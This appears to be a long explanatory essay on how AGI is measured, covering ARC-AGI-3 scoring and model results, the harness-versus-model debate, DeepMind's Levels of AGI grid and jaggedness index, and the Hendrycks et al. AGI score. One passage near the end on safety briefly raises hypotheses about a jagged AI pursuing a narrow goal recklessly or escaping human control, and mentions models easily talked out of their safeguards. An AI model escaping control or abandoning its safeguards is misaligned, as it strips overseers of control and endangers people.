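The Foundation's summary that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is true of people as a group, but it doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts and successes for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, even though the public games are the easier ones. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

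### Scoring by actions

The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a system may reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level that it finishes,

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{actions people needed}}{\text{actions the system took}}\right)^2$$

If people need 10 actions and the system takes 100, its efficiency is 10/100, or 0.1, which is squared to give a score of 1 percent. A system that takes 20 actions scores 25 percent, and one that takes 10 scores 100 percent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought 50 percent was too generous for a system that needs twice as many actions as people. To save money, the Foundation stops commercial models once they have used five times as many actions as people need. A model on course to take 100 actions would therefore stop at 50 and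 score nothing for the level.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of one fifteenth and the last has five fifteenths, so a system that matches people on the first four and fails the last scores 67 percent. The total is the plain average over all the games, so a system can learn nothing in a few games and still have a high total.

At first, the second-best player set the human baseline for each level. The Foundation found two problems with this method. In at least one level, players had to make a choice before they could know which option kept the shortest route open, so a very low count was partly luck. Also, each level's score was capped at 100 percent, so extra efficiency on one level could not make up for a weak result on another. A player who fell short of the baseline on one level but easily beat it on all the others would still finish below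 100 percent.

The Foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on a level's score to 115 percent. Scores rose by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The new baseline is still more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who failed to finish the level. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, if four or five people finish, the third-best result among them becomes the baseline. On a hard level, that person may have done better than most of the people who tried it.

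The scoring covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts actions, which are a reasonable measure of experience within a game, but leaves out priors. The designers try to equalize priors by relying on core knowledge. If that fails, a model that has practiced on a million similar games gets the same score for the same moves as a person who has never seen one.

### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

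When the Foundation launched the test, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models), at 0.5 percent. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower. Two immediate successors to these models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored under 1 percent, and the Foundation found three recurring kinds of error in 160 of their runs, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

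*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score by July was 7.78 percent, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The low score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and the Foundation tested it with two different harnesses. A *harness* is the software around a model that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and gives it tools. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, that carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's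 GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. This surprised the Foundation, which had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games. Instead, performance is close to all-or-nothing. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as a person.

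Astra's notes offer some clues about how it does this. It invented a terse shorthand for each game. One line might record which colored mechanisms to extend or retract, how far, and in what order. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

The system was efficient in its moves but expensive to run. The best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

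Scores have risen further since then. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent with the adapter, and that it scored 70.3 percent with the Standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2 percent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent on the Standard harness, a wider gap than GPT-6.2 Astra's. Tufa Labs won the annual contest, in which systems must run offline, with 72.56 percent.

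### The model or the whole system

The same trained model produced both of Astra's September scores, so it isn't obvious which one measures its intelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 34 points more in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to "none", there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably comes from keeping a fuller record of what has happened in the game.

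Constantin also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still eight times Sol's score, so the headline goes too far in giving Astra no credit.

OpenAI had already argued in July that the standard test handicapped its models. The company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol finished all six levels of one public game when it was allowed to keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

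The Foundation originally excluded special harnesses from its official results because people can build their own understanding of the games into them. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. It scored about 99 percent on the public games, with a second model retrying any game on which the first scored below 80 percent.

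To see how well such help carries over, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of them, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game but stayed at 0 in another. The Foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that gains on familiar games don't transfer to unfamiliar ones. But the researchers hadn't built the harness around either game, so these scores are better evidence that the gains transfer unpredictably.

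The Provider Adapter is harder to dismiss because it contains no advice about games. The Foundation had predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up in commercial products, as step-by-step reasoning had. It now publishes scores for both harnesses.

Google DeepMind favors testing the whole system. Burnell and colleagues argue that separating a model from its surroundings will become impractical, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone would also poorly predict how the product behaves in use. They add that the human brain, too, consists of interconnected systems with different functions.

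They admit that judging the whole system has a drawback. A model then counts as more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory for history. Burnell and colleagues recommend at least giving the human participants the same tools.

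Some ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do work like calculators. In a third setup, Astra could write and run code, and it built separate programs to handle navigation, combat and patrols in the maze game. The people in San Francisco had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint work of the model and its tools.

The human players remembered earlier moves without any equipment, whereas the Standard harness requires a model to write notes to itself. The adapter's 99.9 percent is therefore the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, although the adapter may preserve far more detail than a person could remember. The Standard harness's 62.7 percent is better for comparing models from different companies. It also reveals a real weakness, because Astra didn't always write down what it would need later. The Foundation holds that a future AGI should be able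 to solve the games even with the Standard harness.

Other systems suggest that having a memory matters more than its form. The agents in Frieder's contest entry keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and consult them once the original conversation is too long to keep. The system runs an openly available model on a single graphics processor and learns nothing permanently from the test games. It scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard.

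### Whether "jagged" is the right word

In July, Sol could settle an old conjecture in mathematics, yet it failed at games that untrained people had learned in a few minutes. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description of such models. It holds that they reason well in subjects that their training data cover thoroughly and where answers can be checked exactly. Their strengths and weaknesses would then depend on the supply of data and checkable problems, while human reasoning, according to the Foundation, isn't bound by knowledge of a subject.

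This is more an explanation of jaggedness than an alternative to it, because the word describes a pattern in the results, whatever the cause. Karpathy explains the pattern in much the same way when he remarks that abilities spike near subjects where answers can be checked. The contrast with people is also too strong, since a clever person who knows no law will probably reason badly about a contract.

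Astra's result is a serious problem for the claim that a model can reason only about subjects its training covered. The private games used no language, and the designers had deliberately made them different from the public ones. If the claim were true, Astra should have failed most of them, as earlier models did.

The limit may have been real in March and newer models may have partly overcome it. Astra's shorthand and efficient play both fit this explanation, and ARC Prize believes the model represents "meaningful progress towards generalization". Astra may instead have practiced on many similar games. Developers could generate imitations of the public games, much as they could with the grid puzzles, because a computer can easily check whether a player has won. The Foundation had warned about this before Astra appeared, but it reported nothing about Astra comparable to Gemini's knowledge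 of the color code. The first explanation looks more likely on the published evidence, though only OpenAI knows what was in the training data.

The claim about checkable answers still holds, because winning a game is about as easy to check as any outcome. Astra's score is not evidence that it would learn equally fast in work such as managing people or writing a novel, where feedback is slow and experts disagree about what counts as success.

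### Why the Foundation doesn't call Astra AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a top score would not prove that a system had reached this level. It maintained that position in September, when OpenAI was suggesting that AGI might have arrived. The Foundation's reason is that the test is narrow, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. The games have a tightly limited format with fixed rules and goals, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect.

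Before Astra, the Foundation had treated the gap between people and machines on these games as proof that AGI didn't exist yet. That is consistent with its later position, although critics could accuse it of changing the standard once a machine met it. If AGI means being able to learn any human skill, failing to learn one simple kind of game rules a system out, while learning it leaves other skills untested. The drawback is that no test in the series can confirm that AGI has arrived. At most, the Foundation could run out of tasks that people learn more efficiently than machines.

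Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. Ordinary people may find many such tasks hard too, which would make it difficult for the Foundation to keep its rule that untrained members of the public must be able to solve everything in the test.

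## Levels of AGI and the jaggedness index

The ARC Prize Foundation treats AGI as a line that a system either has or hasn't crossed. In 2023 a group at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with several steps, so that people who disagreed about where to draw the line could still describe a system in the same terms. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can perform at that standard. In 2026 the lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, and a mostly different team adapted the scale to jagged systems in the paper that proposed a formula for jaggedness.

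### Six principles for a definition

The 2023 group examined nine definitions of AGI or something close to it, including Gubrud's and the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. From their strengths and weaknesses the group drew six principles:

- *Capabilities, not processes.* Only what a system can do matters. It needn't think as people do or be conscious.
- *Generality and performance.* Two researchers had argued that chatbots were already AGI because they could turn their hand to so many things. The DeepMind group replied that breadth isn't enough if a system can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong.
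- *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, not physical ones.* AGI doesn't need a robot body. It does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help.
- *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could do a job counts even if laws or safety worries keep anyone from using it.
- *Ecological validity.* Tests should consist of tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than multiple-choice questions.
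- *A path, not an endpoint.* AGI should have levels, much as engineers have levels of automation for self-driving cars.

### The grid

The levels form a grid, with performance down the side and generality across the top. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples, 2023 | General examples, 2023 |
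|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small online tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
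| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A system at the 50th percentile does at least as well as half the people in the comparison group. From level 2 up, the group includes only adults who have the skill being tested, so a test of English writing would compare the system with literate, fluent speakers. General systems at level 5 would be artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues thought that level 2, Competent AGI, best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

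Competent AGI is a higher standard than its name suggests, because the comparison group changes with every task. A system is compared with accountants at accounting and with translators at translation, and hardly anyone is better than the median in both. To qualify, a system would have to reach the median in most skilled work, which no single person does.

"Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Today's models outscore specialists at competition mathematics, so the old ratings are mainly useful as examples of how to apply the grid.

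The examples also show how loosely one can apply the grid. "Levels of AGI" rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, despite hands with the wrong number of fingers. But under the grid's own rule, it should have compared DALL-E 2 with people who can draw, and beating 90 percent of illustrators is much harder than beating most of the public. The paper added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best work.

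### What "most tasks" leaves undecided

A system must meet a level's standard on "most" cognitive tasks to earn that level on the general side of the grid. The paper doesn't specify the tasks, what share of them is enough, or whether some, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

The share of tests that counts as "most" can by itself change a system's level substantially. Suppose a system scores at the 95th percentile of skilled adults on six of ten tests and at the 20th percentile on the other four. If "most" means more than half, the system is an Expert AGI. If it means nine out of ten, some of the weak results count too, and the system falls two levels to Emerging.

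Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, since people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. Elsewhere they gave a stricter rule, under which finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't do adequately is enough to show that the system isn't an AGI at a given level. The unreliable reading of simple pictures that *Humanity's First Exam* found might be enough to deny a model the rating under the strict rule, but probably not under "most tasks".

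The two rules fit together better if testers keep looking for new failures. The group wanted a "living benchmark" that testers would keep adding tasks to, on the theory that once a system has passed nearly all of them, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter. That is a reasonable assumption if the system's weaknesses are scattered at random, but a poor one if they cluster in something as common as looking at a picture. In that case, the share of tests passed depends on how many of them include pictures.

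### A floor with strengths above it

In 2026 Morris and colleagues restated the idea, describing a level of AGI as a capability floor, a general standard that the system maintains, with "spikes" of greater ability above it. For example, a system might have a Competent floor and a Superhuman spike in mathematics.

This describes jagged systems more naturally than a single rating does, and it limits compensability because a brilliant result in one area doesn't raise the floor. Taken literally, however, it is stricter than the 2023 rule. The system with six results at the 95th percentile and four at the 20th has a floor at the 20th, and it would have the same floor if only one result were that low. The paper gives a formula for jaggedness but none for the floor, so it isn't clear how many results may fall below the floor. With a strict minimum, one badly designed test could set the rating for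 the whole system.

Whether to judge AI by its best or its worst performances is partly a matter of temperament. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, observes that people differ in this, and that their preference seems closely related to how capable they think AI is overall. The two don't have to go together, since a pessimist could argue that even the best performances won't change much, and an optimist could argue that even the worst are already useful.

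### Three ways of listing abilities

Both the floor and the degree of jaggedness depend on the list of things to test. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list but don't choose among them, because they think different users need different ones.

One option is to list cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, using a theory of human intelligence like Cattell-Horn-Carroll. Such theories have about ten to twenty top-level categories, few enough to fit on a summary sheet but enough to show major strengths and weaknesses. The inventory by Burnell and colleagues, with ten cognitive faculties, is a later list of this kind. But a list made for people may leave out important things that only machines can do. Also, no one has established that a model with a high score for working memory, for example, will do well at practical work that draws on working memory in people.

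A list of practical skills, such as writing, coding or mathematics, is easier for a customer to interpret, and many benchmarks already test such skills. But there are far too many skills. The US government's occupational database lists 232 work activities, and the European Union's lists about 14,000 skills. Anyone who shortens the list may have no principled way to decide what to drop. The list will also become outdated as jobs and schools change, partly because of AI.

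The third approach starts from deployed impacts, the tasks for which people and companies actually use AI. This gives policymakers the most direct evidence of what is happening in the economy, but the data exist only after people have adopted a system, and the value of a task can change once AI makes it cheap. The approach is also in tension with the 2023 principle of judging systems by their potential, not their deployment.

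### Deriving the index

Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable. Thirteen correct answers on one exam could be a stronger or weaker result than 41 percent on another. The index puts the scores on a common scale by comparing each with human scores, in three steps.

First, convert each score to a *z-score*, which states how far it lies from the human average in units of the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

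$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here x is the system's score on task i, μ (mu) is the human average and σ (sigma) is the human standard deviation. If people average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a system that gets 75 has a z-score of 1.5.

The next step is to clip the z-scores at 3 and −3, so that anything beyond those limits counts as 3 or −3. This keeps one vastly superhuman score from dominating the others. It also prevents infinite values on tasks that no human can do at all, where the human standard deviation is zero.

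Finally, take the standard deviation of the clipped scores, written z′. With N tasks and an average clipped score of z̄′, the jaggedness index is

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar{z}'\right)^2}$$

The result lies between 0 and 3. A score of 0 means the system ranks the same relative to people on every task. It could be excellent at all of them or terrible at all of them, so the index doesn't measure the level of ability and has to be reported with the average or the floor.

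Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, AIME (an American mathematics competition with 15 questions) and ARC-AGI-1 (Chollet's original set of grid puzzles).

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 14.25 (z = 2.29) |
| Visual reasoning (ARC-AGI-1) | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (z = −1.02) | 75% (z = 0.47) |
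| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 1.99 and −1.02 average about 0.49, and each lies about 1.5 from that average, so the standard deviation is 1.50. With only two tasks, the index is always half the gap between the scores. The later model is better at both tasks, and its index is about 0.6 lower because it improved more at the puzzles. Morris and colleagues interpret this as Gemini becoming smoother, though they offer the figures only as a demonstration and don't endorse the two tests.

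### How much the number can bear

Nearly any big improvement would have narrowed the gap in this example, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score could rise by about 2.6 in visual reasoning but only about 0.5 in mathematics. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles. Even a system with perfect scores on both would not be perfectly smooth. Its index would be 0.47, purely because people's scores spread differently on the two tests.

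The human averages also come from different populations. Students qualify for AIME by doing well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle scores come from ordinary adults. If ordinary adults sat AIME, most would presumably get few or no questions right, and both models' mathematics scores would be clipped at 3. The index would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro would still be smoother, but both values depend heavily on who took the exam.

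Clipping hides the most unevenness when a system's strengths are greatest. A system with z-scores of 3 and 10 gets an index of 0, the same as one with 3 and 3, although without clipping it would get 3.5. Morris and colleagues concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful human standard, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). That would make the limit easier to explain, but the index would still ignore differences above it. They also mention the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme scores hardly affect because it relies on medians. That is a doubtful advantage for a measure of jaggedness, since extreme scores are a large part of what it should detect.

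Like the mean scores of systems A and B, the jaggedness index depends on which tests are included. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro took nine mathematics exams, with a z-score of 1.99 on each, and the same single set of puzzles. Its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90, almost identical to Gemini 3 Pro's, without any change in the model.

Standard deviations also treat every step on the scale as the same size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that going from an IQ of 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, although each is one standard deviation. If so, a gap of two standard deviations near the top of the human range may be a bigger or smaller difference in ability than the same gap near the middle. The z-scores still rank a system correctly against people, but averaging them and measuring their spread requires the steps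 to be equal.

The paper doesn't give an index for individual people, whose abilities are also uneven, though the comparison would help readers interpret the numbers. A rough comparison is possible if we assume that both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5 across people, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. About 7 percent of people would then have a gap at least as wide as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about one in 400 would have a gap at least as wide as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. On those assumptions, an index of 0.91 from two tests is unusual for a person but well within the human range.

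### Measurements on real systems

Morris and colleagues left others to estimate the index for real systems. Nobody appears to have published an estimate that covers a full list of abilities, though some later work comes close.

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026), Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues gave parts of a standard adult IQ test to six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and clinical psychologists marked the answers. Human scores on each section average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 for verbal comprehension and 81 for perceptual reasoning, which includes completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from a picture. Those are z-scores of 3.0 and −1.27, so its index for the two sections is 2.13. Both scores are relative to the same sample of people, which removes one weakness of the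 Gemini example. Claude had the highest perceptual reasoning score of the six models, and the other five fell below the first percentile.

Several of these old models reached the top of the human scale for working memory, so Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a harder, nine-part test to track newer ones. The human test asks people to remember at most eight or nine items in a row, while the new one goes up to 1,600. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) rose more than fiftyfold across six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The researchers scored models relative to each other rather than to people, so these scores can't be used to calculate the jaggedness index.

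For one part of the test, the researchers wrote 39 algebra problems about shapes on balanced scales and presented each set of equations both in words and in pictures. Newer models came close to mastering the verbal version but improved much more slowly on the pictures. Since the algebra was the same, the difficulty must lie largely in reading the pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect a basic limitation in how the models are built, but they also mention a shortage of visual training data, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

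In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) measured what they call local jaggedness. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, played one another more than 40,000 times at 50 computer-generated card games with betting. The researchers described each game by five properties, such as how many different situations can arise and how much it helps to plan around one's own hidden cards. A model is locally jagged if its strength jumps between games that are alike on all five. No humans played, so the study doesn't measure unevenness relative to people. Local jaggedness does bear on whether users can predict failures, because a profile with a dozen broad categories can't show that a model will handle one contract well and botch a similar one.

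The card games also show that chance can easily be mistaken for jaggedness. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the ratio of game-to-game variation in the models' relative strengths to the overall differences between models. It was 0.62 before they corrected for luck and 0.34 after, so nearly half the apparent unevenness was noise. The jaggedness index has no such correction. Random error in each score widens the spread between scores, so an index based on short tests, such as a 15-question exam, will tend to be too high.

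### What jaggedness might mean for safety and jobs

Morris and colleagues want developers to publish jaggedness profiles, which give the z-score for each ability, alongside the index. One of their reasons, which doesn't depend on any forecast, is that an overall score would hide what kind of danger a model poses. A very persuasive model that is careless with facts presents a different danger from one that is skilled at cyberattacks and easy to talk out of its safeguards.

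The rest is mostly hypothesis, and the paper generally presents it that way. One hypothesis is that a very jagged system could cause accidents by pursuing a narrow goal with superhuman skill and no common sense, which Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem". Another is that such a system might be less likely than a smooth one to escape human control, because its weaknesses would stop it from carrying out a long and varied plan alone. Both could be true, in which case a high index would go with a higher risk of such accidents and a lower risk of escape, and a falling index would not be good news in itself.

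The paper also suggests that a rising floor could give early warning of dangerous abilities. Planning a biological attack, for example, requires both reasoning and specialist knowledge, and a system with a high floor is more likely to have all the abilities it needs. This is plausible, but the paper offers no data for it and calls for research on how jaggedness relates to actual harm.

The main hypothesis about jobs is that jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who remain valuable wherever the AI is weak. Smooth systems might have little effect until they become cheaper than people, but could then replace workers rapidly. Yet Morris and colleagues also think that a jagged system could replace workers in one sector early, if its floor were around the Competent level and its spikes matched the work. The location of the spikes therefore matters more than the size of the index, which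 doesn't show where they are. The example of the consultants who trusted GPT-4 on the brand case suggests that people can make up for an AI's weaknesses only if they recognise them.

AI research is an early test case. The paper suggests that strength in coding alone might speed up the field, because writing and running experiments takes up so much of researchers' time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up AI research at the company, and reports that the agents' performance remains uneven. If the tasks that agents do badly hold up a project, their success at other tasks will speed it up less than their average performance suggests.

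### Whether jaggedness will last

Morris and colleagues expect AI to remain jagged, but they also present the opposing view. On that view, jaggedness may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might learn whatever abilities it lacked.

Individual weaknesses can disappear quickly. Gemini went from well below the human average to above it on ARC-AGI-1 in one generation, and the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 within months. Weakness in visual perception has lasted longer. It was the main weakness of the models that took the IQ test, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that it still was in November 2026, when overall ability was much higher. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* gives a theoretical reason to expect unevenness to persist, since larger AI systems in its economic model improve on average but remain jagged. That result depends on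 assumptions about how knowledge spreads across tasks, which would not hold for a system that could find and repair its own gaps.

The index would be a poor way to settle the dispute. Once a system had a z-score of 3 or more on every test, clipping would set its jaggedness to 0, even if it were slightly better than the best people at some tasks and thousands of times better at others.

Weaknesses may also move to areas that no test covers. Ethan Mollick, who helped run the experiment with the consultants, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of projects before its release. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) reports that the model's gaps are no longer simple errors. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously punishing literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, but to make it fun. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about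 ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not detected any of them itself.

These are one person's impressions, and Mollick admits that it can be hard to tell whether the model was weak, his instructions were vague or their tastes differed. But noticing that work has gone wrong is close to the metacognition that the 2023 principles require of an AGI. This ability is also hard to turn into a z-score, because that would mean giving a sample of people the same job and agreeing on how to mark the results.

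## An AGI score built from human intelligence tests

Morris and colleagues suggested that testers could take a list of abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but they didn't pick a theory or say how to decide from the results whether a system is an AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did both in *A Definition of AGI*. By their definition, an AGI matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of its mental abilities. They divide human intelligence into ten abilities, test a system on each, and add up the results to get an "AGI score". A system that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

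The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the score. They compare AI with a single capable person, leaving out physical skills. They also reject profit as a test of AGI, because a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

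### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Scores on most mental tests are correlated, but some are more strongly correlated than others. Someone with a large vocabulary is especially likely to know a lot of history, and someone who can picture a shape from behind is especially likely to be good at imagining how a sheet of paper will fold. *Factor analysis* is a statistical method for finding clusters of closely correlated tests in the scores of large groups of people. Psychologists usually interpret the tests in each cluster as measuring a common ability.

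The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of more than a century of these analyses. It arranges abilities in three layers, with Spearman's general factor at the top. Below it are the *broad abilities*, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems and processing what one sees. Each broad ability covers several *narrow abilities*, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). Since the late 1990s, publishers have followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly, when revising nearly all the major IQ tests that clinicians give.

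Hendrycks and colleagues use the two lower layers and replace the general factor with a simple total. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other tests. The researchers don't assume that the same correlations hold in AI, so they don't give these tests extra weight. Whether the correlations hold is a statistical question, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without consulting the psychologists who study it.

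### How a system earns points

Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points, for a maximum of 100. The authors divide those points among narrower abilities and describe tasks for each one, often with a pass mark on an existing benchmark. Three examples show how varied the tasks are:

- *Induction* (4 points). The system takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which each problem is an array of shapes with one missing. The authors keep two private sets, and they present the problems both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system earns one point if it reaches the human median and two if it reaches the 90th percentile.
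- *Adaptation* (1 point). The system sorts cards by a rule that it has to guess, such as matching their colors. The tester says only whether each choice was right, and sometimes changes the rule without warning. Fewer than 15 errors earns the point.
- *Story recall* (1 point). The system reads a new story of about 3,000 words. It then goes through the equivalent of 48 hours of other experience before answering questions about the plot and the characters' motives. The questions come in a new session, and the system may not search the internet.

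Most points are all-or-nothing, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a system has none of the ability. Four points depend on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. To earn them, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5 percent of the questions on the SimpleQA benchmark. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30 percent. A successor that cut this to 6 percent would be far more reliable but would still earn none of the four points.

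The pass marks also set a higher standard than the definition suggests. Full marks require the top grade on college-level exams in two sciences, multivariable calculus for mathematics, and a better score than nine in ten people for induction. Few well-educated adults could meet these and all the other requirements. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 percent describes someone who has mastered every area they test, which is more than having a college degree.

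### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The authors scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adaptation |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and combinations of the two |
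| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucinations, some tests of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Spatial puzzles, searching a scene, part of perception and image-making |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Sounds within words, rhythm, music, part of speaking |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

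The total rose by 30 points in about two years, but at least 12 of those points came from tasks that require taking in or producing pictures and sound, which GPT-5 can do and GPT-4 as tested could not. Those 12 points were four for vision, six for hearing and two for working memory. The biggest gains in other areas were seven points for reasoning and six for mathematics.

Some of the weaknesses overlap. Khoja, one of the authors, discussed them with a journalist in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). The best models did worse than most people on the pictorial version of Raven's matrices, but they scored 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, on the same problems in words. An engineer also found that enlarging the grids in Chollet's puzzles made models much worse at them, although the logic stayed the same. GPT-5 therefore probably lost points for induction more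 because of poor vision than poor reasoning. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues found a similar gap with their algebra problems about balanced scales.

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to fix most of the weaknesses. For example, a small startup called Sesame had better voice models than the largest developers, so they inferred that companies had simply given hearing a low priority. The exception was long-term memory storage. A model's internal settings stay fixed after training, so it can't keep learning from experience. They predicted that fixing this would require a breakthrough about as large as the introduction of models that reason at length before answering.

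### What has changed since

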